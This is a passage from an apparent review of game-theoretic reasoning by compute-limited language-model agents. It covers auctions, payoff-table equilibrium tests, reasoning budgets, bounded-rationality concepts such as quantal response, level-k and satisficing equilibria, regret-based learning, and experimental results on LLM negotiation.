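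Under a hard cap on computation, the guarantee covers a single offer. The price determines what the bidder should compute, so it uses its budget to find out whether its value is above that price. But the guarantee can fail when one budget must cover several sales. Suppose an agent that can do only one computation gets an offer at 0.3, where learning its value is worth 0.045, and may later get an offer for a different item at 0.5, where learning its value is worth 0.125. It should save the computation if the later offer has more than a 36% chance of arriving, and that chance depends on whether earlier bidders accept.

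Second-price auctions can still work reasonably well without a dominant strategy. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) studies auctions of identical goods in which each bidder knows only a set of values it might have, not their probabilities. It proves that every dominant-strategy auction does badly in this setting, but that the Vickrey auction's worst-case performance is close to the best possible if bidders avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. For one item, the Vickrey auction does well because bids stay close to values. If every bidder knows its value to within a range of width 0.1 and bids somewhere in that range, the winner's value is at most 0.2 below the highest. An agent with a fixed inference budget can bid this way using a rough estimate of its own value, without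 modeling its rivals.

### Language models as bidders

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests language models in a card game whose auctions require bidders to work out their own values. Players collect sets of four animals, and the final score is the total value of the completed sets multiplied by their number. For example, three sets worth 1,250 in total score 3,750, while two sets worth 1,800 in total score 3,600. The value of a card therefore depends on what the player already has and which sets the player can still complete.

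Seven cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 242 four-player games against each other and three simple programs. The models ran at low reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The main auctions had several open rounds, and the winner paid its own bid, so truthful bidding wasn't a dominant strategy. A program that tracked cards and estimated its rivals' money ranked second, ahead of six models and behind only Gemini 3 Flash, which won 72.9% of its games.

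Some models failed at calculations much simpler than an equilibrium bid. In 1.2% of auctions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid more money than it had, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 0.87%. The three programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also bid about twice an animal's set value both early and late in the game. Gemini 3 Flash bid about a quarter of the set value early on and 2.5 times that value late, when a card was more likely to complete a set.

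Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 1,500 output tokens per call and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite about 80, yet they were the two best models. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the most tokens and came ninth among the ten models and programs. However, Müller and Müller compared different models and didn't vary the budget of any one model. They also note that the programs received exact data, while the models had to extract it from text. Some of the overbidding may therefore come from misreading numbers. A developer could catch such errors by having ordinary software compare each bid with the agent's funds before submitting it.

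## Language models and unfamiliar payoff tables

In the cattle-trading game, models may have lost money partly because they misread numbers scattered through the text. A payoff table removes most of that difficulty by listing every payoff in one place. Language models do well on famous tables such as the prisoner's dilemma, but their training data contains the answers many times.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on payoff tables it couldn't have memorised. Each table described a two-player zero-sum game with random whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9. The model had to reply with only a mixed strategy for each player, in a fixed format, so it couldn't write out its reasoning.

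A table counted as solved if the best of four attempts had an exploitability below 20% of the payoff range, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. This standard is loose enough that two players who each choose heads 59% of the time in ordinary matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, would pass.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
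| Mixing all actions equally | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Safest single action | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solved tables | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on solved tables, first attempt only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained on exploitability scores | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

The untrained model did much worse than a rule that always plays the "safest single action", the one whose worst possible payoff is highest. A program can find this action in one pass through the table. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success on 2×2 tables to 10%.

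Nie and colleagues trained the model only on 2×2 and 3×3 tables, so its success on larger ones suggests that it learned something more general than a list of answers. Reordering the rows and columns also made little difference to its scores. One version learned to copy solutions from a linear program. The other received only a score based on exploitability, and its results varied widely, with three training runs solving 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 tables.

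### Why the trained model fails at 12×12

The model trained on solutions solved only about 1% of random 12×12 tables. Nie and colleagues first checked whether long prompts caused the failures. They padded 3×3 problems with irrelevant text to match the length of the 12×12 prompts, and the model still solved 83% of the padded problems.

They then extended 3×3 tables to 12×12 without changing the equilibrium, by adding actions that a player should never use because another action always does better once the other side's bad actions are ruled out. The model solved 95% of these tables, but only 6% of the 12×12 tables whose extra rows and columns were filled with random payoffs. It can therefore read a 12×12 table and write out twelve probabilities, but it usually fails when most of the actions could be part of the equilibrium.

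The 95% figure may be somewhat inflated. The added payoffs lie outside the original range, so they widen the tolerance if it is set at 20% of the whole table's range. If they doubled the range, for example, a pair of strategies could pass with an exploitability of up to 40% of the original range.

A larger table can also be easier to solve approximately. When Nie and colleagues drew payoffs from a normal distribution, playing every action with equal probability, which takes almost no computation, passed the test for an approximate equilibrium on every 20×20 table, while the trained model passed on 37%. This works because averaging over 20 random payoffs makes every action about equally good, and a few extreme payoffs widen the tolerance.

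These results provide little evidence about frontier models, because Nie and colleagues didn't test one with tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. They let the 9-billion-parameter model write out some working, but it still solved only about 4% of 12×12 tables, even after training on worked solutions. They also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but only 8% of its replies followed the required format, so its near-zero score isn't a reliable measure of its reasoning. A model that can run code could also use a linear programming tool to solve a zero-sum game with known payoffs. Its inference budget would then only have to cover copying the table correctly and using the answer.

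### Does more reasoning lower exploitability?

Models can also have trouble using an equilibrium after working it out, as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did in matching pennies. Claude Haiku 5.5 had similar trouble. Foster read 20 replies that it gave as the column player, and 17 stated the right probabilities. But in ten of the 20, the model then chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability, as if a 75% probability meant it should play that action every time.

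In this version of Foster's game, the large prize is four times the base prize. The row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. Top earns $4q - 1$ more than Bottom, and Right earns $2p - 1$ more than Left. In equilibrium both differences are zero, so the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left a quarter of the time.

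Foster ran three open models with reasoning off and on. The exploitability figures below follow from the models' choice frequencies, assuming the same model plays both roles.

| Model | Reasoning | Top | Left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | Off | 65.2% | 56.3% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.8 | On | 99.4% | 2.3% | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 | Off | 55.8% | 32.5% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 | On | 99.8% | 16.2% | 0.51 |
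| Nemotron 3.5 | Off | 54.2% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | On | 97.2% | 47.4% | 0.47 |

Reasoning made Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 more exploitable and Nemotron 3.5 slightly less so. But when the large prize was eight times the base, reasoning lowered exploitability for all three models, from 1.27 to 0.88 for Qwen3.8, from 0.30 to 0.15 for Gemma 4 and from 1.53 to 0.53 for Nemotron 3.5. With the larger prize, a model loses much more by not playing Top when the opponent often chooses Left, and reasoning mostly corrected this mistake.

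However, the immediate answers were more predictable than these averages suggest. With a base prize of $100 and a large prize of $400, Gemma 4 without reasoning always chose Top when the prompt listed it first and never when the prompt listed it second. Overall, it chose Top exactly half the time, which is the equilibrium rate, but an opponent that knew the prompt could have predicted every choice.

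Other tests of reasoning budgets do not measure exploitability. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) gave a model either no thinking tokens or 2,000 to predict what other agents would do. The extra tokens improved its predictions in bargaining games, raising its score from 0.792 to 0.860 in one comparison. In negotiation games, they improved predictions when the model had no record of the other agent's behaviour but made them worse when it had a longer record. The comparison covered only five agents in each type of game. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) varied GPT-5.1's reasoning effort in Avalon, a game of hidden roles, and average thinking time rose from 7.5 to 107 seconds per decision. This comparison used only 18 games, too few to estimate how exploitable the play was.

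Extra reasoning can also hurt performance outside games. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to stop or continue reasoning at budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

A hard cap can make a model appear to play an equilibrium when it hasn't answered. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Kimi K2 often reached the 1,024-token limit while still reasoning, and the game software then filled in a default move. In a sealed-bid auction, that default was half the bidder's value, which is the equilibrium bid. It replaced 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids. The first version of the paper had treated such defaults as the models' own choices.

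### Predicting imperfect play

If agents don't reach Nash equilibrium, game theorists have other concepts that might predict their behaviour. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but better actions are likelier. The usual version gives action $a$ the probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}},$$

where $U(a)$ is the action's expected payoff against what the other players actually do. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. At $\lambda = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The users in the inference market chose providers by the same rule, with β in place of λ.

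In level-k reasoning, players think a fixed number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and, in this game, picks each action half the time. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players can be wrong about what the others will do, unlike in an equilibrium.

The table applies these concepts to the game above. In each row, both players have the same λ or the same level. A level-1 column player is indifferent between its actions, so it is assumed to mix evenly.

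| Concept | Top | Left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 66% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Quantal response, λ = 4 | 62% | 28% | 0.11 |
| Level 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Level 3 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Level 4 | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| Level 5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Quantal response equilibrium doesn't fit most of the models Foster tested at any λ. A quantal response player can choose Top more than half the time only if Top is the better action, which requires the column player to choose Left more than 25% of the time. With reasoning on, four of the six models chose Top in most replies as the row player but Left in fewer than 25% as the column player. GPT-6 Luna and Nemotron 3.5 erred in the direction that quantal response equilibrium predicts, but they would need a different λ for each role. Luna's choices fit a λ of about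 11 as the row player and 0.7 as the column player.

Level-k does better because it allows for mistaken beliefs. Qwen3.8 chose Top 99.4% of the time and Left 2.3% of the time, which is almost exactly level 2. Foster reads Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies as level 1 when it was the row player and level 2 when it was the column player. As the row player, Gemini usually predicted that its opponent would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As the column player, it predicted that its opponent would go for the large prize, so it always chose Right. If it had predicted, as the row player, that its opponent would reason this way too, it would have chosen Bottom. It took this extra step in two of the ten row replies that Foster read.

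The third concept doesn't use probabilities. Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, assume that each player $i$ uses one of its $k_i$ best actions against the other players' actions. If every $k_i$ is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium without mixing. Only about 63% of games have such an equilibrium, but nearly every game with many players has a satisficing equilibrium if one player may use its second-best action.

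In Foster's game, no outcome is stable if both players must best-respond, and every outcome is stable if both may use their second-best action. If only the row player may use the second-best action, the stable outcomes are Top with Right and Bottom with Left. Qwen3.8 roughly played the first. Satisficing equilibrium uses only the ranking of actions, so it treats these two outcomes alike, even though the row player could gain 1 by switching in the first and 3 in the second. For the same reason, it gives the same prediction whether the large prize is four or eight times the base prize. Pradelski and Tarbush designed the concept for games with more actions, and note that the games in existing experiments have too few actions to test it properly.

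### Can a token budget set the parameter?

A developer who knows an agent's token budget would like to calculate λ or $k$ from it before the agent plays. Unless that is possible, these concepts can only describe the agent's behaviour after it has played.

No such calculation exists for λ. λ also depends on the units of payoff, so stating the same prizes in cents instead of dollars divides it by 100. Artola Velasco and colleagues had to adjust for payoff scale when choosing their β. They started from experiments on people, where λ was between 4 and 16 for payoffs from 0 to 1, and rescaled that range to 800 to 3,200 for a market where a typical answer was worth half a cent. For a language model, λ also depends on the sampling temperature, which a developer can change without altering the budget.

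*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* fitted λ to five models in a bluffing game. Each player saw a private number from 1 to 6, claimed to have at least that number and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, but the fitting used payoffs that didn't match the game as played. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted new choices at least as well. A more formal description of the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate with low numbers from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. A λ fitted to one version of a prompt may fail on another version of the same game.

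Quantal response equilibrium may also be hard to compute. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, note that no efficient method is known to work for every game and every λ. They prove that an efficient method exists if players are also sufficiently averse to the risk created by their opponents' randomness. Their range of risk aversion and λ doesn't depend on the game or on a computation budget, and it includes values that reproduce average human play in 13 experimental games.

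Level-k connects more naturally to tokens, because each step of thinking about the opponent uses some. If a step uses 500 tokens, an agent with 4,000 can take at most eight. But taking more steps doesn't always bring play closer to equilibrium. In Foster's game, the choices cycle, and level-4 players are more exploitable than level-1 players. Extra steps do help in the beauty contest, where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level 0 guesses 50, levels 1, 2 and 3 choose about 33, 22 and 15, which get closer to the equilibrium of 0.

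People's first guesses in this game average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18, between levels 2 and 3. In Teo's tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the level seemed to depend on the model's size and the general type of game. Teo concludes that the models recall a suitable level instead of working one out for the specific game. If so, a larger token budget wouldn't necessarily raise the level.

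Researchers usually infer levels from choices. *CHBench* (2025), for example, fits mixtures of four levels to models' play. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that placed reasoning models near three steps and people below two. It also explains that such estimates can mislead because different levels may lead to the same action. In Foster's game, levels 1, 2 and 5 all choose Top. The paper therefore designs games in which each level leads to a different action, although a model could still choose an action without going through the steps.

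Satisficing equilibrium has the most direct link to a budget. Pradelski and Tarbush observe that an agent with $m$ actions and too little time to evaluate them all can evaluate $m - k + 1$ and choose the best of those. At worst, it has missed the $k - 1$ best actions, so its choice is still in the top $k$. If evaluating an action takes $c$ tokens and the agent has $B$, where $B$ covers at least one action but no more than all of them, then

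$$k = m - \lfloor B/c \rfloor + 1.$$

Suppose an agent has 100 possible offers, needs 200 tokens to evaluate each one and has a budget of 4,000. It can evaluate 20, so its choice is guaranteed only to be among the top 81. If it picks the 20 at random, its choice will rank about fifth on average. The formula gives a prediction before play, but it assumes that the agent evaluates each action correctly and knows what the others will do. If the agent misjudges either, $k$ again has to be estimated from its behaviour.

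### Choosing prompts instead of actions

Another approach looks for equilibrium among the people instructing the model, without correcting the model's mistakes. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes games in which each player chooses a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt into probabilities over actions. Two prompts are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own.

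Foster's results for Qwen3.8 provide an example. Suppose two developers both use this model, and each must either tell it to answer immediately or switch on reasoning and tell it to think step by step. With the choice frequencies above, their expected payoffs are:

| | Column player's model answers immediately | Column player's model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Row player's model answers immediately | 2.25, 1.48 | 1.38, 1.65 |
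| Row player's model reasons | 2.68, 1.44 | 1.07, 1.97 |

The column player's developer does better with reasoning in either case. The row player's developer should then choose an immediate answer, because reasoning would make its model pick Top almost every time against an opponent that almost always picks Right. These choices form an equilibrium between the developers in which one deliberately gives its agent less computation. The agents' resulting play isn't close to an equilibrium of the original game, because the row player could earn 1.98 instead of 1.38 by always choosing Bottom, but neither instruction makes Qwen3.8 do that.

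Zhu's example uses rock-paper-scissors and reports a payoff of 0.075 for one pair of prompts. The probabilities given yield a payoff of 0 for that pair, as they do for the other three, so every pair is an equilibrium. The example still shows that an equilibrium among prompts need not be an equilibrium among actions. One of the prompts makes the model choose paper 60% of the time, and an opponent free to choose any action could earn 0.4 per game by always playing scissors.

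Zhu proves that an equilibrium exists whenever each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random. Limiting the length of prompts makes the list finite. Halpern and Pass proved a similar result for programs.

An LLM-Nash game has no λ or $k$ to fit. The token budget is one of the conditions under which the model turns a prompt into an action, and a developer can measure the resulting choices at any budget. If two developers have 1,000 prompts each, 2,000 sets of measurements are enough to calculate the payoffs for all one million pairs. But the measurements apply only to that model, budget and game, so predicting what the same agents would do with twice as many tokens requires running them again. Developers who haven't tested all the available prompts may also miss a better one, so they face the same problem as the agents, who failed to complete their search for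 a best response.

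## Language-model agents in repeated negotiation

An agent that can't work out a best response in advance may still find a good strategy by playing many times and doing more of what works. If every agent does this, their play can approach an equilibrium that none of them computed. The equilibrium they approach depends on what they learn from each round.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single best action in hindsight. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices in each of 100 rounds and earns 40 in total. If asking the best single price in every round would have earned 52, the seller's regret is 12, or 0.12 per round.

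The multiplicative weights algorithm keeps average regret low whatever the opponents do. It gives each of $N$ actions a weight of 1 and then repeats two steps:

1. Choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. After the round, multiply every action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what that action would have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. For 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the best setting is about 0.136, so an action that would have earned 1 gains about 15% in weight.

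The proof tracks the total weight. Let $G$ be the algorithm's expected payoff over $T$ rounds and $G^*$ the payoff of the best single action. The total starts at $N$ and ends no lower than $e^{\eta G^*}$, the final weight of the best action. A standard inequality shows that in each round the logarithm of the total rises by at most $\eta$ times the algorithm's expected payoff, plus $\eta^2/8$. Therefore

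$$\eta G^* \le \ln N + \eta G + \frac{T\eta^2}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{G^* - G}{T} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ gives the smallest bound, $\sqrt{\ln N / (2T)}$. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, average regret is at most about 0.034.

The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. A contract with nine terms and ten options for each has a billion possible versions, and the bound after 1,000 rounds is only about 0.10. But each update changes a billion weights. Ordinary software can do this, whereas a language model capped at 4,000 tokens could write out at most a few thousand of them.

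The algorithm also requires the payoff that every action would have earned, and a negotiator usually sees only the response to the offer it made. A variant called Exp3 estimates the missing payoffs, but its bound is $\sqrt{2N \ln N / T}$. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.21 for ten possible offers. For a billion, it is far above 1, the highest possible payoff, so it provides no useful guarantee.

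### From low regret to correlated equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret leads to Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of the players' average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets, so two players with 10 actions each are within 0.068 of equilibrium after 1,000 rounds. In other games, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, so these results don't contradict the hardness results for computing Nash equilibrium.

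A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. A coordinator draws a combination and privately tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by doing anything else. The two auction bidders, for example, could each value only one of two items and did better if they chose different ones. A coordinator could toss a coin to decide which bidder values which item. Each bidder would then expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.208 if they chose at random independently, and neither would want to switch.

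Low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain by ignoring a coordinator's recommendations and committing in advance to a single action. If every player's average regret is at most ε, the record of their joint play meets this condition to within ε. The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because their shared history links their choices.

The condition allows behaviour that a player could easily improve on. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always choose the same action as each other, and use each action a third of the time. They tie every round, and neither would do better by always playing rock. But a player who is about to play rock knows that the other will too, and should switch to paper. A stricter kind of low regret rules this out by comparing each action with its alternatives in only the rounds where the agent used it.

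Regret is also calculated without accounting for retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Halpern and Pass's payoffs, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 100 rounds each have a regret of 200, because each would have earned 2 more per round by defecting if the other had kept cooperating. A tit-for-tat player would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Because regret leaves this out, agents that minimise it in this game learn to defect.

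### Learning the opponent's whole strategy

To sustain cooperation, an agent has to predict how its opponent would react to a defection, not just the opponent's next move. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that do this in games that continue indefinitely. Each agent starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes play. Before acting, it draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to that strategy for the rest of the game. Kang argues that this procedure describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because a model samples its answers.

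An agent that acts on one sampled strategy loses some payoff while it is unsure. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, the bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

The convergence result for these agents has four main conditions:

- The opponent's actual strategy is on the agent's list and has a positive probability.
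- The agent eventually puts almost all its probability on strategies that call for the same response as the actual one.
- The agent computes a best response to the strategy it draws and carries it out.
- At least one player can commit to a fixed action, face a best response to it, and still earn as much as it could guarantee itself by mixing.

The last condition excludes matching pennies, where a player who commits to heads is certain to lose. It allows the invoice game, because honest billing always earns the contractor 2 and no mixed strategy guarantees more.

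Kang proves that under these conditions, for any ε above 0, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays that close. This measure gives little weight to differences that appear only in distant rounds. The proof builds on a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If an agent's initial beliefs don't rule out what happens, its forecasts become accurate along the path of play, and near-best responses to accurate forecasts are close to equilibrium. The agents can stay wrong about situations that never arise. The theorem doesn't give an upper bound on the number of rounds convergence takes.

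### One-step and long-run equilibrium

Kang also analyses simpler agents that predict only the opponent's next action and best-respond to it. Under similar conditions, these agents converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Agents that plan for the rest of the game can instead reach a long-run equilibrium in which both cooperate.

The experiments used copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a pricing game between two shops and a market where a seller can secretly lower quality. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the pair's actions met each test. For the second and third tests, the prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it.

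| Test | Immediate answer | Predict the next action | Plan against a sampled strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| The cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The cooperative path, with payoffs learned from noisy results | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The gap between planning and predicting one action is the largest possible, but the software around the model did much of the planning. The model only had to identify the opponent's strategy from a small list. The software then simulated several replies and chose the one with the highest payoff. The list also left out strategies that would have been hard to distinguish from the cooperative one. The experiment shows that such agents can follow a cooperative equilibrium described to them, but it doesn't show that they would find one unaided.

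### Where a cap breaks the convergence proof

A cap on computation per decision most directly limits an agent's ability to find a best response. The theorem requires each agent's planning error to shrink to zero, but further rounds give the agent more evidence without more computation per decision. If the game is so complicated that a capped search always finds a plan worth 0.05 less than the best one, even when the agent knows its opponent's strategy exactly, the error will be as large in round 10,000 as in round 10. The agents might still settle near an approximate equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't cover them. An agent that can save partial results between rounds has a better chance of meeting the theorem's requirement, because it can build on computation from earlier rounds.

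A fixed token budget also makes it hard to consider every strategy an opponent might be using. With two players and two actions each, there are 32 deterministic strategies that respond only to the previous round and about 2 million that respond to the previous two. An agent that has 4,000 tokens and uses 200 to compare each strategy with the record of play can check only 20. If the opponent is also learning, its strategy is its whole learning procedure, which is unlikely to be among the strategies the agent checks.

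### Simulating the opponent before each offer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, give up on listing strategies and have a language model imitate the opponent instead. Their method adapts smooth fictitious play, in which an agent records how often its opponent has used each action, adds a little random noise to its own expected payoffs against that record, and picks the action with the highest total. Its average regret shrinks at the same rate as with multiplicative weights. But negotiators rarely send the same message twice, and no agent can compare every possible message, so Liu and colleagues approximate both parts:

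1. The agent thinks of several different strategies and writes an offer and a message for each.
2. A second model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays its part. If it is unsure, it assumes the reply that is best for the agent.
3. The two models simulate the rest of the negotiation after each candidate offer.
4. The agent sends the candidate with the highest simulated payoff.

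No fixed strategy could replace this adaptation, because for any such strategy, Liu and colleagues construct an opponent that accepts a deal only after the message the strategy is least likely to send. Models also didn't adapt much on their own. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row with access to their history, an agent's average payoff was mostly about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

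The simulation's accuracy depends on how closely it imitates the opponent. If the opponent has five turns and the imitation's probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points on each, the simulated value of a plan is off by at most 10% of the highest payoff. Choosing the best plan by simulation can then lose up to 20% of the highest payoff, because the simulation may overrate the chosen plan and underrate a better one. Liu and colleagues incorrectly state that the loss is at most 10%.

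In the main experiments, either a buyer with a budget of 63 faced a seller with a cost of 43, or two agents traded resources that they valued differently. The next table shows how Gemini's average reward changed with the number of candidate offers. The token figures are calculated from the logarithms in the paper. The paper doesn't state the units of reward.

| Candidates | Tokens | Multiple of baseline | Gain in reward | Gain per 100,000 extra tokens |
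|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25,000 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 149,000 | 6 | 4.27 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 278,000 | 11 | 12.13 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 543,000 | 22 | 12.93 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 707,000 | 29 | 12.73 | 1.9 |

The first four candidates account for almost all the gain. Later differences are much smaller than the margins of error, so the last 430,000 tokens produced no measurable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less, reaching 6.47 with ten candidates while using about 26 times as many tokens as its baseline.

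An agent's reward depends on how it uses its tokens as well as how many it has. Switching on ordinary reasoning raised Qwen3's reward by 11.18 as a seller but slightly lowered it as a buyer, while simulation raised it by 18.54 as a seller and 10.04 as a buyer. An agent can run the simulations in parallel, so the method may fit a time limit but not a token limit.

None of this shows that the agents reach equilibrium. The regret guarantee applies when an agent compares all its actions, and this agent compares only a handful. In the resource game, two agents that both used the method produced the highest combined value, which Liu and colleagues describe as a more efficient equilibrium. But they didn't test whether either agent could have gained by negotiating differently.

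### Knowing the other side's preferences

An accurate model of the opponent isn't enough if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Payoffs ranged from 0, the value of walking away, to 1, the best possible contract.

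| Who knows the other's preferences | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The fall in the seller's payoff was small and could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain a strategic seller would have made. The sellers understood the information, since their reasoning often named the buyer's priorities correctly, but they moved their offers towards those priorities without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

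Cosentino and colleagues also told agents to name something to give up and something to demand before every offer. Deals between informed agents were no more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. An agent can propose a sensible trade each turn without having a plan for the whole negotiation.

Researchers can measure how far a model falls short of a best response when its opponent follows a known rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, programmed a negotiator with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and attitude, and computed a near-optimal strategy against it. They ran 13 models at the highest reasoning effort available. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% of what the computed strategy would have, GPT-5.5 66.6% and GPT-4o-mini 22.2%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own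 limit with each offer earned 42.7%.

The researchers then gave the models better information. Exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the computed strategy, but when the model was told the actual traits, it did better than that strategy. GPT-4o-mini couldn't use either kind of information, and 98% of its gap remained even after it was told the actual traits.

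Over ten rounds of negotiation, the error in every frontier model's stated beliefs about its opponent stayed level or grew. Kang's theorem requires forecasts to become accurate eventually, and ten rounds are too few to rule that out, but many negotiations end even sooner.

### The cost of slow agreement

Even when agents agree on an efficient deal, they may take longer to reach it than they would in equilibrium. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each round of delay multiplies a side's payoff by its discount factor, which is between 0.4 and 0.9 and known to both sides.

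Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every move is a best response given the player's beliefs, and the players update those beliefs correctly from what they see. If the buyer makes the first offer, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer in round 2. In this equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

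| | Equilibrium | All models | Strongest tier | Weakest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Share of possible surplus before delay | 100% | 95.4% | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Share of possible surplus after delay | 96.4% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.4% |

Stronger models found better contracts but took longer, and the two effects cancelled out. Qwen3-Max secured 98.7% of the surplus before accounting for delay and 50.8% after. Part of the delay arose because sellers opened with an average of 60.5 units, roughly halfway between the two demand levels, instead of testing whether demand was high.

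The models also divided the surplus more evenly than they would in equilibrium. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

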